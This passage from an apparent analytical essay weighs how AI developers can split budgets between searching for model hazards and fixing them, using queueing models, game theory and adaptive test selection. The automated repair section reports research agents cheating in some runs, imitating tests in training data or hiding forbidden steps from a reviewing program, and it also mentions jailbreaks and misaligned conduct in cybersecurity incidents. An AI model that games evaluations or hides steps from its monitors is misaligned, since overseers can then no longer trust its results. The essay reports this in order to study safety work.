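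Slow repair also gives attackers more time. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) model weaknesses as a queue, which each one leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. They find that successful attacks can increase even if AI speeds up both sides equally. This is partly because, if twice as many weaknesses appear each month and attackers exploit the same share of them, there are twice as many break-ins. In data on more than 4,000 open-source vulnerabilities, they also find that a few patches took extremely long, which keeps the backlog high long after the weaknesses appeared.

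### How to split the budget

A developer with a fixed budget should move money to whichever activity prevents more harm with its next dollar, until the two are equal. For hazards that need both a search and a fix, more searching prevents almost no harm while engineers have a backlog they can't clear. If a fix costs $100,000, each dollar of repair prevents $6.72 of harm, because a hazard that is never fixed does $672,000 of harm over its life. This changes abruptly once the backlog is gone, because there are no known hazards left for extra repair money to fix. The developer should therefore fund enough repair to fix about as many hazards as the search will find.

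Suppose the total budget is $1 million a quarter. An even split pays for five fixes, and the number of unfixed hazards settles at 100. Spending $0.19 million on searching and $0.81 million on repair lowers that number to 38, because engineers can fix all eight or so hazards that evaluators find. Harm falls from $4.0 million to $1.5 million a quarter.

If the developer can choose the total as well, the cost of repair changes the carry-over rule slightly. Let k be the cost of one fix. Finding a hazard this quarter instead of next means paying k now, when waiting would have saved some interest and left a chance that the hazard lapsed. The developer should therefore replace the harm rate D in the rule with

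D − [1 − β(1 − δ)]k

which is $40,000 − 0.0595k in the running example. The table shows the settled budgets.

| Cost of one fix | Search budget a quarter | Repair bill a quarter | Hazards left |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0.58 million | $0.09 million | 12.0 |
| $100,000 | $0.54 million | $0.93 million | 13.2 |
| $400,000 | $0.35 million | $3.58 million | 21.0 |

If each fix costs $100,000, repairs account for almost two-thirds of the spending but barely change how much searching the developer should do. A budget that covers only evaluators and computing time would therefore omit most of the cost.

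Sometimes it is cheaper to apply a fix without checking whether there is a hazard. Suppose reviewing a suspicious permission costs $1,000 and withdrawing it costs $5,000 in disrupted work. Reviewing first costs $1,000, plus another $5,000 if the permission turns out to be dangerous. If the permission is more than 80 per cent likely to be dangerous, withdrawing it immediately is cheaper. If the probability is below about 0.15 per cent, a review isn't worth its cost.

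Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation*, reach a similar result for income support and landmine clearance. Their best policy treats the highest-risk cases directly and checks the borderline ones. The best cutoff for dividing the budget depends only on the relative costs of treating and checking. They assume that the risk scores are as accurate as the available data allow, which would be optimistic for AI hazards.

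### Preventing break-ins or ending them

Majumdar and Chavan study a different split, between finding a weakness before an attacker does and repairing the damage after a break-in. When the defender in their game can buy both, there are five possible outcomes. In four of them attacks continue, and the defender buys neither, only discovery, only repair, or both. In the fifth, the defender buys enough protection to deter the attacker.

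In their numerical example, an attacker has a 50% chance of breaking in if the defender spends nothing extra on discovery or faster repair. The first unit of discovery would prevent a loss of 2, and the first unit of faster repair would prevent a loss of 6. If each costs more than the loss it would prevent, the defender buys neither. Deterring the attacker is worthwhile if discovery costs 1 or less per unit, or if repair costs 0.25 or less per unit.

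With prices of 1.5 for discovery and 2 for repair, the defender buys some of both. The chance of a break-in falls to a third, and the expected time under an attacker's control falls from 0.5 to 0.204 units per opportunity to attack. About 90 per cent of the extra money goes to repair, even though repair costs more per unit. The example uses illustrative numbers, but it shows why a developer might pay for faster incident response even if it prevents few incidents.

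### Choosing what to test

Evaluators also have to divide the search budget among scenarios. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested their adaptive policy, which did so well with 50 trials, by replaying 824 recorded runs of an AI agent on 70 airline customer-service tasks. For each task, the policy keeps a range of plausible failure rates and draws one at random. It multiplies the draw by an impact score, from 1 for looking up information to 5 for an irreversible action, and runs the task with the highest result. A task with few trials has a wide range, so it occasionally gets a high draw and another run. The policy also uses task descriptions to estimate which untested tasks the agent is likely to fail.

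The table gives the share of impact-weighted failures found, compared with a tester who knew every result in advance.

| Trials | Even spread | Adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 86% |
| 100 | 26% | 80% |
| 300 | 37% | 90% |
| 700 | 81% | 99.7% |

The advantage shrinks at large budgets because the adaptive policy runs out of informative trials. With 50 trials, it used less than 3 per cent of them on tasks that never failed, compared with 34 per cent for the even spread. But a much simpler rule, which multiplied impact by the failure rate so far and chose a task at random 10 per cent of the time, found 82 per cent, so most of the gain doesn't require a sophisticated policy.

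The gain is probably smaller for a developer looking for new hazards. The study counts every failed run, so a task that fails ten times for the same reason counts ten times, although the developer needs to find that flaw only once. It would make sense to stop running a task once engineers know why it fails, and to run it again after the fix. The results also come from one agent in one setting.

Adaptive testing can also neglect areas with no past findings, so hazards there go unfound. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials is unexamined rather than safe. Reserving a fixed share of the budget for such areas prevents this neglect. Suppose evaluators run 500 trials a quarter and reserve 10 per cent for an area with no past findings. If a hazard there causes a failure in one trial out of 20, those 50 trials have a 92 per cent chance of revealing it. With only two trials,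 the chance would be 10 per cent. The developer can start with a 10 per cent share and adjust it as findings come in.

### Fixes that fail

A fix that fails unnoticed is worse than an item in the backlog, because the hazard remains but no one is tracking it. Majumdar and Chavan show that repeated testing can make up for imperfect repairs, but removing the hazard takes longer than it would if every repair worked. If evaluators find a hazard with probability q and the repair works with probability r, each round removes the hazard with probability qr.

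If a fifth of fixes failed in the running example, and the search budget stayed the same, the number of hidden hazards after each round would rise from 11.9 to 16.8. The extra harm would be about $195,000 a quarter. A retest that caught every failed fix in time for engineers to correct it would be worth up to that amount, less the cost of the corrections. By the rule of three, it takes about 60 clean retests to show that a particular prompt now fails less than 5 per cent of the time.

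A repair can also work and then fail later, because further training may weaken a model's safeguards. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping every confirmed attack in a permanent test set, along with harmless requests that the system should still accept. Without the harmless requests, a filter that blocked everything would pass. The set has to grow with the number of repairs. If a developer has made 100 fixes and each update undoes 2 per cent of them, two old hazards return with every update. With one update a quarter, this would raise the inflow of hazards in the running example by a fifth.

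When developers don't know why a model misbehaved, training may also remove the visible sign of the problem and leave its cause in place. Anthropic examined its models' conduct in the cybersecurity incidents and could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning was less common in later models and suspects that changes in training were responsible. Its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, so it added tests for the same behaviours, including a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up and no permitted solution.

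These tests can show whether the behaviour returns in similar situations. They would be much weaker evidence if developers trained the model on near-copies of them, since the model might learn to behave well only in the tested situations. The hazard model represents the damage from such training as lower search productivity. If the training made every hazard ten times as hard to find but no less harmful, 47 hazards would remain after each round instead of 12, even with the larger search budget this would justify. No measurements show how often real fixes make hazards harder to find in this way.

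### Automated repair

AI agents may make some fixes much cheaper. In an early example, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) used an agent to reduce flattery, political bias and one type of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) through further training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tried this on ten problems, including deception, invented facts and reward hacking.

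For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model with two to seven billion parameters. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five safety tests at once, without seeing the test questions. A separate program rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

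The top method for each problem also improved results on a test the agents did not know about. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in almost all comparisons they reduced the problem in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. In a supplementary experiment, however, improving the score on a single test did not produce a fix that worked elsewhere. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that training can improve a score without removing the underlying problem.

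Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method did better than the researchers' ideas on all seven problems that those ideas covered. For deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

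An agent costs roughly $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the cost of training and testing the models. The agents also need supervision. Monitoring found that agents cheated in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, for example by building training data to imitate a test or hiding a forbidden step from the reviewing program. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs, but any cheating the monitors missed would still be in the results.

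An earlier version of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had a bolder title. The later title is more accurate, because all ten problems already had public tests. Somebody still has to discover a new problem and work out how to measure it before agents can fix it this cheaply. Without such a test, the undetected errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues could make a failed fix look like a success.

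If automation cut the cost of a fix in the running example from $100,000 to $10,000, the combined budget would fall from $1.47 million to $0.67 million a quarter. The search budget would rise slightly, from $0.54 million to $0.58 million. The search budget would rise much more at a developer that could previously fix only six hazards a quarter, because evaluators could now find more without adding to the backlog.

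In Majumdar and Chavan's game, by contrast, cheaper repair can reduce spending on discovery. In their numerical example, the defender stops buying extra discovery if the price of repair falls from 2 to below about 1.7. Their result differs because repair in their game ends a break-in whether or not the defender had already found the weakness. For a developer, cheaper fixes should therefore justify more searching, but cheaper incident response could justify less.

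Cheap fixes can be worth buying even if they are less reliable. With a search budget of $0.58 million, a $10,000 fix that fails a fifth of the time costs less overall than a $100,000 fix that always works, if each hazard does less than about $170,000 of harm a quarter. Above that level of harm, the reliable fix is better value.

### Warning signs in the records

A developer can use its own records to tell when the money is in the wrong place:

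- The backlog grows for several rounds in a row, or the oldest serious item keeps getting older. More searching will mostly make the list longer until repair catches up.
- Evaluators find hazards that engineers had already marked as fixed. If a fifth of fixes failed in the running example, about 18 per cent of the finds in a settled round would be repeats.
- Finds fall, but the share of planted flaws that evaluators catch does not rise. If search productivity halved in the running example, finds would drop from 9.4 to 5.4 in the first round, which might look like progress. They would then climb back to 8.7 as missed hazards accumulated, by which time 26 would remain after each round instead of 12.
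- Serious hazards wait as long as minor ones. Either the priority labels are wrong, or the engineers who could fix the serious hazards are too busy.
- A growing share of hazards comes to light through incidents instead of evaluations, so the developer learns of them only after they have done harm.
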